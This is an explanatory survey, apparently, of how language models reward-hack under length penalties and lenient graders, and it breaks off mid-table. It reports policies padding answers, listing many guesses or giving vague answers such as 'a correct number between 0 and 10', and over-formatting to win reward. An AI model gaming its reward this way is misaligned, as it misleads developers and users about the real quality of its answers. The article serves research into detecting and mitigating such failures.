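# Reward hacking through verbosity and hedging when language models are rewarded for speed or brevity

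## How speed, brevity and hedging enter a model's reward

Reward hacking means raising a training score without improving, or while worsening, the quality it is meant to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that scored well. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the classic example of a boat-racing game that rewarded collecting items as well as winning. The trained agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

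Language models have their own forms of reward hacking, and many involve length. Developers often add a term to the training reward that favours short or fast answers, because long ones are slow and expensive. This usually makes answers shorter, but a model can also earn the reward without becoming more useful, by putting text where it isn't counted towards length, naming several answers at once, leaving out a warning that the reader needed, or giving up early.

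### Policy, reward and advantage

The policy is the language model in training, treated as a rule that maps a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and the tokens so far. In most setups, the reward is a single number given after the last token, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Yang and colleagues note that in classic reinforcement learning the environment usually decides when an episode ends, whereas a language model ends its own by emitting a stop token. The policy can therefore also learn to adjust the length of its responses to increase its reward.

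The number can come from people, at one remove. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Its score then serves as the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

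Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi$ the policy. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the policy from before this stage of training.

The alternative is to train on answers that a program can check, by comparing a final result with the known solution or by running code against tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that developers have moved in this direction because checkable rewards sustain much longer optimisation. When Baldo and colleagues trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing on a reward model alone, the reward model's score kept climbing while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. But checkable rewards are narrow, because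 a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

Wang and colleagues describe the common difficulty using $r^*$ for what the developers actually want and $\tilde r$ for the stand-in that they can compute. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards responses with a high $\tilde r$ and a lower $r^*$. In what follows, $Q$, the measured quality of a response, is always a $\tilde r$.

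One training algorithm needs a closer look, since its arithmetic decides what a length penalty does. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. As Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, write it, response $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

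where $R_i$ is its reward and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, a negative one less likely. Only the comparison within the group counts, so a bad response gains ground if its neighbours are worse.

### Why developers pay for brevity

Training tends to lengthen responses, sometimes without improving them. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with plain GRPO on mathematics problems. On the MATH-500 benchmark, its average response grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, however, its responses got shorter and its accuracy rose. They also trained a chat model on a reward model's score, and its average response length on one benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, in part because reward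 models tend to give longer responses higher scores. Its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, but a version trained with a length penalty scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, which suggests that the extra length contributed little.

Generating more tokens costs more, makes users wait even for answers to simple questions, and worsens their experience, according to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025). Readability is a separate and less settled consideration. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose.

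Users notice latency, the time in seconds they wait for a response. A reward could depend on latency directly, but Zhu and Li explain that most work on concise reasoning doesn't even measure it, because it varies heavily with the hardware, the serving software and the size of the model. A response's token count is the same on any machine. Since a model generates text token by token, the count also tracks latency reasonably well on any fixed system. It is still a proxy, as are the steps or tool calls that developers count when the model acts as an agent.

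### Two ways to charge for length

Write $L$ for the length of a response in tokens. The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed price $\lambda$ for each token:

$$R = Q - \lambda L$$

The other basic form multiplies measured quality by a factor that shrinks as the response grows:

$$R = Q \cdot f(L)$$

A length cap that gives zero reward to any response over the limit is a special case of a multiplicative penalty, with $f(L)$ dropping from 1 to 0 at the limit. Discounting, the standard way to make later rewards worth less in reinforcement learning, is closely related, because it would multiply a reward at the end of a response by a number that falls with every token. Yang and colleagues observe that almost everyone who trains language models switches discounting off, and that its use for controlling length is largely unexplored.

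The additive and multiplicative forms have different effects when every sampled response is wrong. Suppose GRPO samples four wrong responses of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, so $Q = 0$ for each. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the additive form gives them rewards of −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8. The average is −0.5, and the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training strongly reinforces the 200-token wrong answer. Reducing $\lambda$ tenfold would not change this, because the standard deviation would also shrink tenfold and the advantages would stay the same. Under the multiplicative form, all four responses score zero, so their advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

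Li and colleagues prove more generally that an additive penalty adds length to the advantage with a fixed weight, whether or not the responses differ in quality, while a multiplicative penalty scales the influence of length by the quality score. In their experiments, the additive penalty caused a rapid fall in length and a loss of task performance at every $\lambda$ they tried, and the multiplicative one did not. The multiplicative penalty is their own method, and it can also go wrong. When its factor was too strong, responses became much shorter and most of the gain in performance disappeared.

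The multiplicative form also needs a quality score that is never negative. If $Q = -2$, a longer response has a smaller $f(L)$, which brings its reward closer to zero, so a long bad answer gets a higher reward than an equally bad short one. Raw reward-model scores can be negative; Li and colleagues map theirs to the range from 0 to 1 before multiplying.

Developers can also attach a condition, or gate, to a reward. With a format gate, a response that lacks the required form gets no reward or a fixed low one. With a correctness gate, a response gets a secondary reward, such as one for brevity, only if its answer is correct.

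### Two things called hedging

"Hedging" covers two habits that penalties and graders treat quite differently. The first is expressing doubt, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) calls linguistic confidence, with examples such as "probably", "might" and "I am not entirely sure". Such words help readers to the extent that they match where the errors are, and at present they match only weakly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

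The other habit is naming many possible answers, or one vague enough to include them, so that a grader finds a match. A response can do this in a confident tone.

Graders for short factual questions have needed explicit rules about which hedged answers to accept. Under the rules for OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the right names of Barack Obama's children are accepted even if the response includes a caveat about being unsure and needing to double-check. But when the question asks which Dutch player scored in a certain football match, a response that names the right player and a second one is marked incorrect, even if it adds "I think" to the second name. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) changed the rule in *SimpleQA Verified* to allow a response to mention several candidates if it eventually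 commits to one, and the grader marks that answer. If the response never commits, the question counts as not attempted. They made the change so that models would not benefit from listing possible guesses.

The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is looser. It accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the correct one, and tells the grader to ignore linguistic cues. Read literally, these instructions don't penalize a model for expressing doubt, and they could reward it for giving a broader answer.

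Reward models, by contrast, tend to score answers lower when they express doubt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of candidate answers. The models' accuracy in picking correct answers over incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. All five also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it, the opposite of what a reader would want. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found the same bias in the human annotations that reward models learn from, and *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found it in general-purpose language models used as judges.

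With a typical reward model, both the quality score and a length penalty discourage a response from expressing doubt. With a loose grader, the length penalty discourages listing several candidate answers, but the grader rewards it. Expressing doubt can also increase the reward when a judge counts definite errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models that describe images, uses one rule to discourage both hedging and listing candidates. It counts phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "A or B", allows a certain number without penalty, and cuts the reward exponentially for each one beyond that.

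### Why a model rewarded for brevity may write more

It sounds paradoxical that a price on length could leave a policy padding its answers. The paradox goes away once the penalty and the grader enter the same sum. Take a response and a longer version of it. Let $\Delta L$ be the number of extra tokens and $\Delta Q$ the change in measured quality that they bring. Under the additive penalty the reward changes by $\Delta Q - \lambda \Delta L$, so the longer version wins whenever

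$$\Delta Q > \lambda \Delta L$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$ per token, a 20-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.02. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the hedge names a second candidate that raises the chance of a match from 30% to 40%. The expected score then rises by 0.10, five times the penalty. For the same gain, a hedge of any length under 100 tokens would still increase the expected reward. GRPO keeps the order of rewards within a group, so on average training will favour the hedged answer.

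The inequality can hold whether or not the extra 20 tokens help the reader. If they make the answer better, the policy is doing what its developers hoped for. The policy is reward hacking when $\Delta Q$ comes from a weakness in the grader.

Raising the per-token penalty $\lambda$ works badly as a remedy. The penalty outweighs the reward for that hedge only when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.005. At 0.005, the penalty on a 200-token derivation is already 1.0, the entire reward for a correct answer, so the policy does better to skip the derivation and guess. In general, if padding earns more reward per token than honest work, any per-token penalty high enough to remove the padding will also remove the honest work.

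By the same inequality, a 20-token caution stays in the response only if the grader values it at more than 0.02. Many cautions matter a great deal to a few readers but very little to the average annotator, so they are easily lost. When the reward model penalizes expressions of doubt, $\Delta Q$ is negative and the caution lowers the reward even without a length penalty.

Multiplying measured quality $Q$ by a length factor $f$ changes the penalty for padding, but padding still raises the reward if it increases $Q$ by a larger proportion than it lowers $f$. Li and colleagues use $f(L) = 1/(1 + 0.33\,L/\bar L)$, where $L$ is the response's length and $\bar L$ is the average length in the group. Adding 20 tokens to a response of average length, say 200 tokens, lowers $f$ by about 2.4% if the average stays the same, so $Q$ must rise by about 2.5% of its own value to compensate. That is a rise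 of 0.012 from an expected score of 0.5, but only 0.0025 from 0.1. The required rise is therefore smallest on questions the policy mostly gets wrong, which are also the questions where a list of guesses can raise the score most.

### Four routes to unearned reward

The documented cases differ in their details but keep to a few routes:

- Text can sit where the penalty does not count it, so that $\Delta L$ is zero in the formula while the server still generates every token.
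- A grader can overpay for coverage, as in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), where a model for recognising emotions listed many emotion words because each one raised its chance of a match.
- A brevity term can pay for short wrong answers, as it did in the group of four above.
- Pressure against one trait can move onto another that the reward measures less well.

The last of these is the hardest to anticipate. Yang and colleagues warn that every term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Fein and colleagues give a reason: the superficial features in preference data correlate with real quality and with each other, so correcting for one tends to shift the bias to another. This can happen even when the reward has no length term. *ClaimDiff-RL* trained an image-captioning model on a judge's single overall score. Invented details soon became rarer, but the captions also became much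 shorter and left out more of what was in the picture.

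## Reward models trained on human preferences pay for length

Developers who penalize length are often correcting for a reward that already favors longer responses. By 2023 several groups had noticed that RLHF made responses longer, but most had dismissed the growth as a by-product of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it mainly to the reward model, which had turned a small imbalance in the preference data into a strong bias toward length. Some of the best reward models now score wordy answers lower, at least on mathematics problems, but using a language model as a judge can still make a policy wordier.

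### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets of paired answers. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. Stack came from technical question-and-answer forums, where the answer with more upvotes counted as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one of them unhelpful.

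For each collection, they trained a reward model and then optimized a policy against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm at the time. The starting policy had learned only by imitating example answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
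| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from moving into longer bands, and only 2% came from higher rewards within bands. The 2% figure is shaky because the old and new policies hardly overlapped in length, but the share was still only 15% for a second policy kept closer to the starting model. The share was higher on Stack, partly because responses there were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

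The last row of the table comes from a blunter test. Singhal and colleagues threw the reward model away and trained the policy on

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{L}{T} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is the response's length and $T$ a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. This reward contains no information about what the response says. A panel of language models, standing in for human judges, nevertheless preferred the resulting policy to the starting one about as often as it preferred the policy from ordinary RLHF.

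Singhal and colleagues warn that the panel may simply have favoured long answers, but length alone did not always win. When they sampled eight responses from the starting policy and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on the length reward won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. They guess that the penalty for diverging from the starting model prevented repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptively to reach the target length. Without that penalty, its win rate on WebGPT dropped to 53%. The extra text may therefore have been useful to readers. On this measure, however, the reward model did no better than a rule that counts tokens.

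### From a slight preference to a strong slope

The way a reward model learns partly explains how a 56% majority for longer answers can double the length of a policy's output. Developers usually assume that answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then adjust the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

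Suppose that a reward model could detect nothing about two WebGPT answers except which was longer. The best it could do is to give the longer one a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23$$

The reward model scores the longer answer slightly higher in every pair, even though people preferred the shorter answer in 44.3% of cases. Those cases reduce the longer answer's lead but don't reverse it for any pair.

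A real reward model can also use an answer's content, so it should learn the exceptions to the preference for length if it can detect what they have in common. Singhal and colleagues tested this by recording, over several passes through the data, how much higher the preferred answer in each pair scored than the rejected one. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. When the difference was large, the longer answer had usually scored higher, whether or not people had preferred it.

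This may explain why WebGPT has the weakest length imbalance in its labels but the strongest correlation between length and reward. Its reward model was also the least accurate, agreeing with 61.5% of the labels, compared with 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD. Presumably it had learned few features besides length that predicted people's choices.

A policy's responses to one prompt often differ more in length than in quality. The correlations in the table come from sets of eight responses to the same prompt, in which the longer ones tend to score higher. Training makes those longer responses more probable, so the next batch is longer on average, and its longest responses again tend to score higher. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even a very small increase in reward with length would have this effect if little else separated the responses.

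Preference labels set no limit on how long the policy's responses can grow. The WebGPT answers that people compared averaged 169 tokens, but the trained policy's answers averaged 230. On RLCD, the average rose from 45 tokens in the compared responses to 94 in the policy's. Responses stop growing when the penalty for diverging from the reference model outweighs the gain in reward, when they reach a length cap, or when extra length no longer raises the reward model's score.

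### Which countermeasures worked

Singhal and colleagues tried seven fixes, and none worked on all three datasets. Several changed the reinforcement learning but not the reward model. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128. The panel still preferred the shorter responses to the ordinary RLHF ones 49% of the time, so the extra hundred or so tokens had added almost nothing it valued. On RLCD, the same change had a win rate of only 41%.

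An explicit length penalty did badly. The penalty added $(1 - L/N)\,s$ to the reward, where $N$ is a maximum length and $s$ is the running standard deviation of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. On RLCD, the penalty shortened responses from 94 tokens to 72, but the new policy won only 44% of comparisons with the old one. If a reward model mostly rewards length, penalizing length leaves the policy with little to learn from.

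Changing the preference data produced the best single result and some of the clearest failures. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every length difference. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the policy's responses shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's 203. The panel preferred them to the 257-token responses from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model agreed with only 52.6% of the labels, little better than chance. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation, which was still 0.62.

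Another fix, which did not target length directly, added preference pairs in which the rejected answer was a good answer to a different question. This made the reward model's scores depend on relevance. The correlation between length and reward fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets with no loss of accuracy, though responses became clearly shorter only on WebGPT.

### The same growth without a reward model

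Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A reward still exists implicitly. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, it is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

so a response has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than it was under the reference model. DPO never scores newly generated text during training, and one might expect this to protect it from the spiral that lengthens responses in RLHF.

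In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of assistant conversations, where preferred answers were 5% longer than rejected ones on average, and on summaries of Reddit posts, where preferred summaries were 8% longer. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

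The implicit reward hardly correlated with length on the answers in the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the policy itself had written. A developer who tested the reward only on the datasets would have found almost nothing wrong. Such checks generally have this weakness, and there is now a proof that audits cannot certify repairs of this kind.

Park and colleagues put a length penalty into the DPO loss. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $L_w$ and $L_l$ for their lengths, the loss for one pair becomes

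$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + \alpha(L_w - L_l)\big)$$

When the preferred answer is longer, the last term supplies part of the required lead, so the pair changes the policy less. The term is negative when the preferred answer is shorter, which makes the pair change the policy more. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this correction.

On the conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. The run with the penalty kept improving for two full passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers little more than half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that the easy gains from length kept ordinary DPO from learning subtler features. When they compared penalized and ordinary runs with the same average answer length, the penalized runs had win rates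 close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries.

### A reward model with two heads

A per-token penalty tries to offset the length bias without removing it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead trained a reward model to separate length from quality. The model has one shared network with two output heads, one for a quality score $r_Q$ and one for a length score $r_L$. The training loss has three terms.

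The first fits the human comparisons, and it uses the sum of both scores:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_Q(y_w) + r_L(y_w) - r_Q(y_l) - r_L(y_l)\big)$$

People's choices do depend on length to some extent, and the length head gives the model somewhere to put that dependence. A further term decides which head carries it:

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line, calculated over a batch of responses. The correlation term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The last term pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle, so that they draw on different directions in the shared network. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra terms, so Chen and colleagues normalize the weights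 to rule that out. After training the reward model, they discard the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

They tested the method on about 22,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while agreement with the human labels fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies trained on the quality head scored higher than the alternatives at every average length above 210 tokens. Eight college students who compared responses of similar length also preferred the ones from these policies. A plain per-token penalty also helped, but less.

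The repair was less complete than the correlation suggests. The repaired reward model picked the answer people preferred 82.4% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 45.4% of the time when it was the shorter one. The latter figure was up from 39.3% before the repair but still worse than chance. One possible reason is that the correlation pools responses to different prompts, whereas training depends on the choice between two answers to the same prompt. Another is that people's reasons for choosing the shorter answer are harder to learn.

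### Fitting the curve

A Pearson correlation of zero between reward and length rules out only a linear relation. The relation could still be curved, and Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) set out to learn its shape before removing it in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*.

One method for removing length bias starts with an ordinary reward model that has this bias. A small network is then trained to predict the model's score from response length alone. Next, the reward model is trained to fit the human comparisons while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Because the reward model's bias changes as it trains, training alternates between the two networks every eight steps.

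The fitted curve was steep and nearly straight up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it flattened, and in some cases it sloped slightly downward. A fixed penalty per token suits such a curve poorly, because a penalty large enough to cancel the bias in short responses would overcorrect in long ones, where additional tokens earned little or no extra reward.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic's conversation data. These are their results with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where DPO used labels from each reward model in turn:

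| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Average tokens after DPO | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 61.7% | 58.6% |
| Per-token penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 62.9% | 57.7% |
| Two heads | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 63.2% | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 67.3% | 62.2% |

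The fitted curve narrowed the gap between the two accuracies from 24 percentage points to 8, largely by losing correct choices on pairs where the longer answer had won. Zhao and colleagues argue that many of those choices had been correct only because the better answer happened to be longer. The improved policies that resulted support this argument. A second model, Gemma2-9B, showed the same pattern with a smaller gain in win rate. The researchers did not test the repaired reward in a full reinforcement learning run, where a policy has many more chances to find any remaining weaknesses.

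### Reward models in 2026

Developers of newer reward models have curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested the results on grade-school math problems, where a solution can be longer without being more or less correct. For each problem, they had a language model write a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The padded version was about 477 words long, compared with 171 for the unpadded one. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

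They also tested a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations separately over padded and concise solutions, and took the difference between the averages as the model's direction for verbosity. They then subtracted the part of each activation that lies along that direction before the model computed its score. The table shows accuracy before and after the correction.

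| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Only the oldest model, DeBERTa, rewarded length. It performed at chance when the solutions were equally long, and its 83.7% accuracy on padded answers came almost entirely from favoring padding, so the correction returned it to chance. The four newer models penalized length. Padding the correct solution lowered their accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points, so a policy could earn more reward with a short wrong answer than with a long correct one. The correction recovered most of the loss in three of them, but its effect on Skywork-Llama-8B was too small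 to be statistically significant. Some of the original loss may have been justified, because a small language model wrote the padding and could have made the solutions worse.

The reversal may not extend beyond mathematics. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that also covers chat and safety, all five models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. This could be because the models were still biased toward length or because the longer responses were better.

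Expressed doubt is a bigger problem for the newer models than padding is. The loss on hedged correct answers averaged 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Even on mathematics questions that they got wrong, all four newer models scored the correct answer higher without the hedge more than 99% of the time. Removing the direction for doubt in the same way brought the average loss to within 4 points of zero for every model. The models then generally scored direct answers higher on questions they could answer and hedged answers higher on questions they couldn't, which is closer to what a reader would want.

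General-purpose language models are a common alternative to reward models, but they can also favor length. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. In one set of runs, GPT-5 scored every response. In another, an agent chose a suitable reward for each prompt, often a program that checked the answer. The paper reports that outputs from the GPT-5 runs were 30% longer than those from the agent runs, but the average lengths it lists imply 43% for Llama and 48% for Qwen. Responses from the GPT-5 runs were also about a third longer than those the models gave before this training.

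It is hard to say how much of that was padding. The Qwen model trained under GPT-5 had the highest score for conversation, but GPT-5 also assigned that score. On grade-school mathematics, where a program checked the answers, the model scored 92.0%, slightly below the 93.7% of the less wordy alternative.

The same experiments also produced a formatting failure. Feng and colleagues trained the Qwen model separately on three conventional reward models, and all three versions scored zero on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, where the model had scored 32% before this training. All three improved on a harder mathematics benchmark, so they had not lost the ability to do arithmetic. The harder benchmark required the final answer in a box, while GSM8K required it after four hash signs. The trained models put every answer in a box, so the GSM8K checker found no answers to mark. Feng and colleagues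 call this format hacking, although a reward that gave the hash signs too little weight is enough to explain it.

### When the longer answer is better

Not every preference for length is a bias. A fuller explanation is often more useful than a brief one, and users sometimes ask for detail. Zhao and colleagues concede that human preferences may depend on length, in which case a reward with no correlation to length has lost some information about what people prefer. Grading a response against a list of points complicates this further, because a longer response can cover more of them.

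In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge of creative writing. GPT-4 nearly always chose the longer piece when the difference in length was large, but the longer pieces might have been better, so this result couldn't establish a bias towards length. They then compared GPT-4's choices with human choices in an existing dataset of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer and often disagreed with those who had chosen the shorter one. People in that dataset also tended to prefer longer answers, so the test detects only a preference for length beyond the human one.

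Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, define length bias without using human choices as the standard. A reward model is biased if it scores a longer answer higher when its content is the same or worse. To test for this, they rewrite one answer to match the other's length without changing its meaning, then score the pair again. If the ranking flips in more than half of such comparisons, they count the original preference as biased. The method depends on the rewrites preserving the content, which they check with an automatic classifier.

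Length-controlled evaluation applies a similar idea to whole policies by estimating how they would compare if their responses were equally long. Singhal and colleagues did this with their 20-token bands. Chen and colleagues trained each method under many settings, plotted the judge's score against average length, and compared the best score each method reached at a given length. The length-controlled win rate that Zhao and colleagues reported comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that statistically adjusts GPT-4's verdicts to remove the influence of length.

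All of these methods can overcorrect. If a policy improves by adding a necessary step or a warning, the added text makes its answers longer, and a comparison at equal length can hide part of the improvement. The methods also don't correct the judge's other biases, including any bias against expressed doubt.

If a policy writes less and still wins more often with a judge known to favour length, that is more convincing than a win rate that has to be corrected for length. The balanced Stack data produced such a result, with 148-token responses beating 257-token ones. So did the fitted curve, which raised the uncorrected win rate from 61.7% to 67.3% while cutting 80 tokens. This argument works only if the judge favours longer responses. With a judge that resembles the newer reward models, a policy could win simply because its responses are shorter.

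## Graders that can be satisfied by covering several answers

A grader that compares responses with a known answer may accept a list or a vague phrase. An uncertain policy can then score higher by covering several answers than by choosing one, even if the grader does not reward length itself.

Language models sometimes gave several answers to a question even before anyone rewarded them for it. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) found that all 14 models it tested sometimes used more words than needed when told to answer concisely, for example by repeating the question, adding ambiguity or listing possibilities. The paper calls this verbosity compensation. GPT-4 did it about half the time. On all five datasets, models were more uncertain when their responses were wordy. This matters for training because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already samples. If the policy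 produces lists and vague answers mostly when it is unsure, GRPO will compare them with single guesses on the questions where those guesses are least likely to be correct.

### An answer compatible with everything

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), by the GLM-V Team of Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, presents two models that reason about images. It describes pilot runs in which language models graded some of the answers. After more than 500 training iterations, the policy earned high rewards for answering a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light".

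If the true count was 7, the policy's answer doesn't contradict it, so a grader that looks for contradictions will find none. A stricter grader would check whether a reader could recover 7 from the response. The word "correct" may also have helped, since it makes the answer true whatever the count is. The team reports the answers but not the graders' reasoning, so this explanation is a guess.

A length penalty would have done little here. The vague answer is only a few tokens longer than "7", so a penalty of 0.001 per token would lower its reward by less than 0.01 relative to "7". Listing every number from 0 to 10 would lower the reward by several times as much. If a grader accepts both, a length penalty may only lead the model to replace the list with the vague phrase. A length cap is even weaker because it doesn't penalize lists that fit under it, and TikTok's query rewriter padded its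 output up to the cap.

The team's eventual reward system relies less on a language model's judgment. For mathematics, a program checks whether numerical answers match the reference within a tolerance, and a language model may judge only non-numerical answers. The team also recommends testing each grader on the kinds of answers it will grade. The team requires the policy to mark its final answer so that it can be extracted reliably, but this doesn't stop the policy from putting a vague phrase between the markers.

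The team also converted multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones so that lucky guesses would earn less reward. The trade-off is that a model can fill a blank with a vague answer, which it can't do when it has to pick from fixed options. The reward therefore depends more on the grader's ability to reject answers that hedge instead of guessing.

A bad grader for one task can also damage training on tasks with good graders. In a separate experiment, the team used a carefully tuned grader for science and mathematics and a poor one for questions about several images. The policy learned shortcuts that exploited the poor grader. After step 150, its reward on science and mathematics stopped rising, and its benchmark scores in those subjects dropped sharply.

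### Emotion words at no extra charge

The grader in *AffectGPT-RL* is a formula, so we can see exactly what it rewards. The model names the emotions of a person in a video and can use any words to do so. The formula first merges different forms of a word, then merges synonyms, and then groups the results using an emotion wheel, a diagram that places specific emotions under broader ones. It computes precision ($P$), the share of predicted groups that are right, and recall ($R$), the share of true groups that the response found. The reward is the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, averaged over five wheels.

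If a person is happy and surprised, the response "happy" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for a score of 0.67. Adding "joyful" and "cheerful" does not change the score if all three words fall into the same group. Adding a different emotion raises the score to 1 if it is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong. The addition raises the score on average whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, so a second emotion can be worth including even when it is probably wrong.

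The trained model wrote long, redundant lists of emotion words, which took longer to generate and were harder to read. The researchers responded with three penalties, each of which multiplies the score by a factor. All three factors equal 1 when $n \le m$, where $m$ is the number of true labels and $n$ is the number of words in the answer. The table gives their values for longer lists, and its last two columns show performance on a test of open-vocabulary emotion recognition.

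| Penalty | Factor when $n > m$ | 2 labels, 6 words | Score, single run | Score, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 68.39 | not reported |
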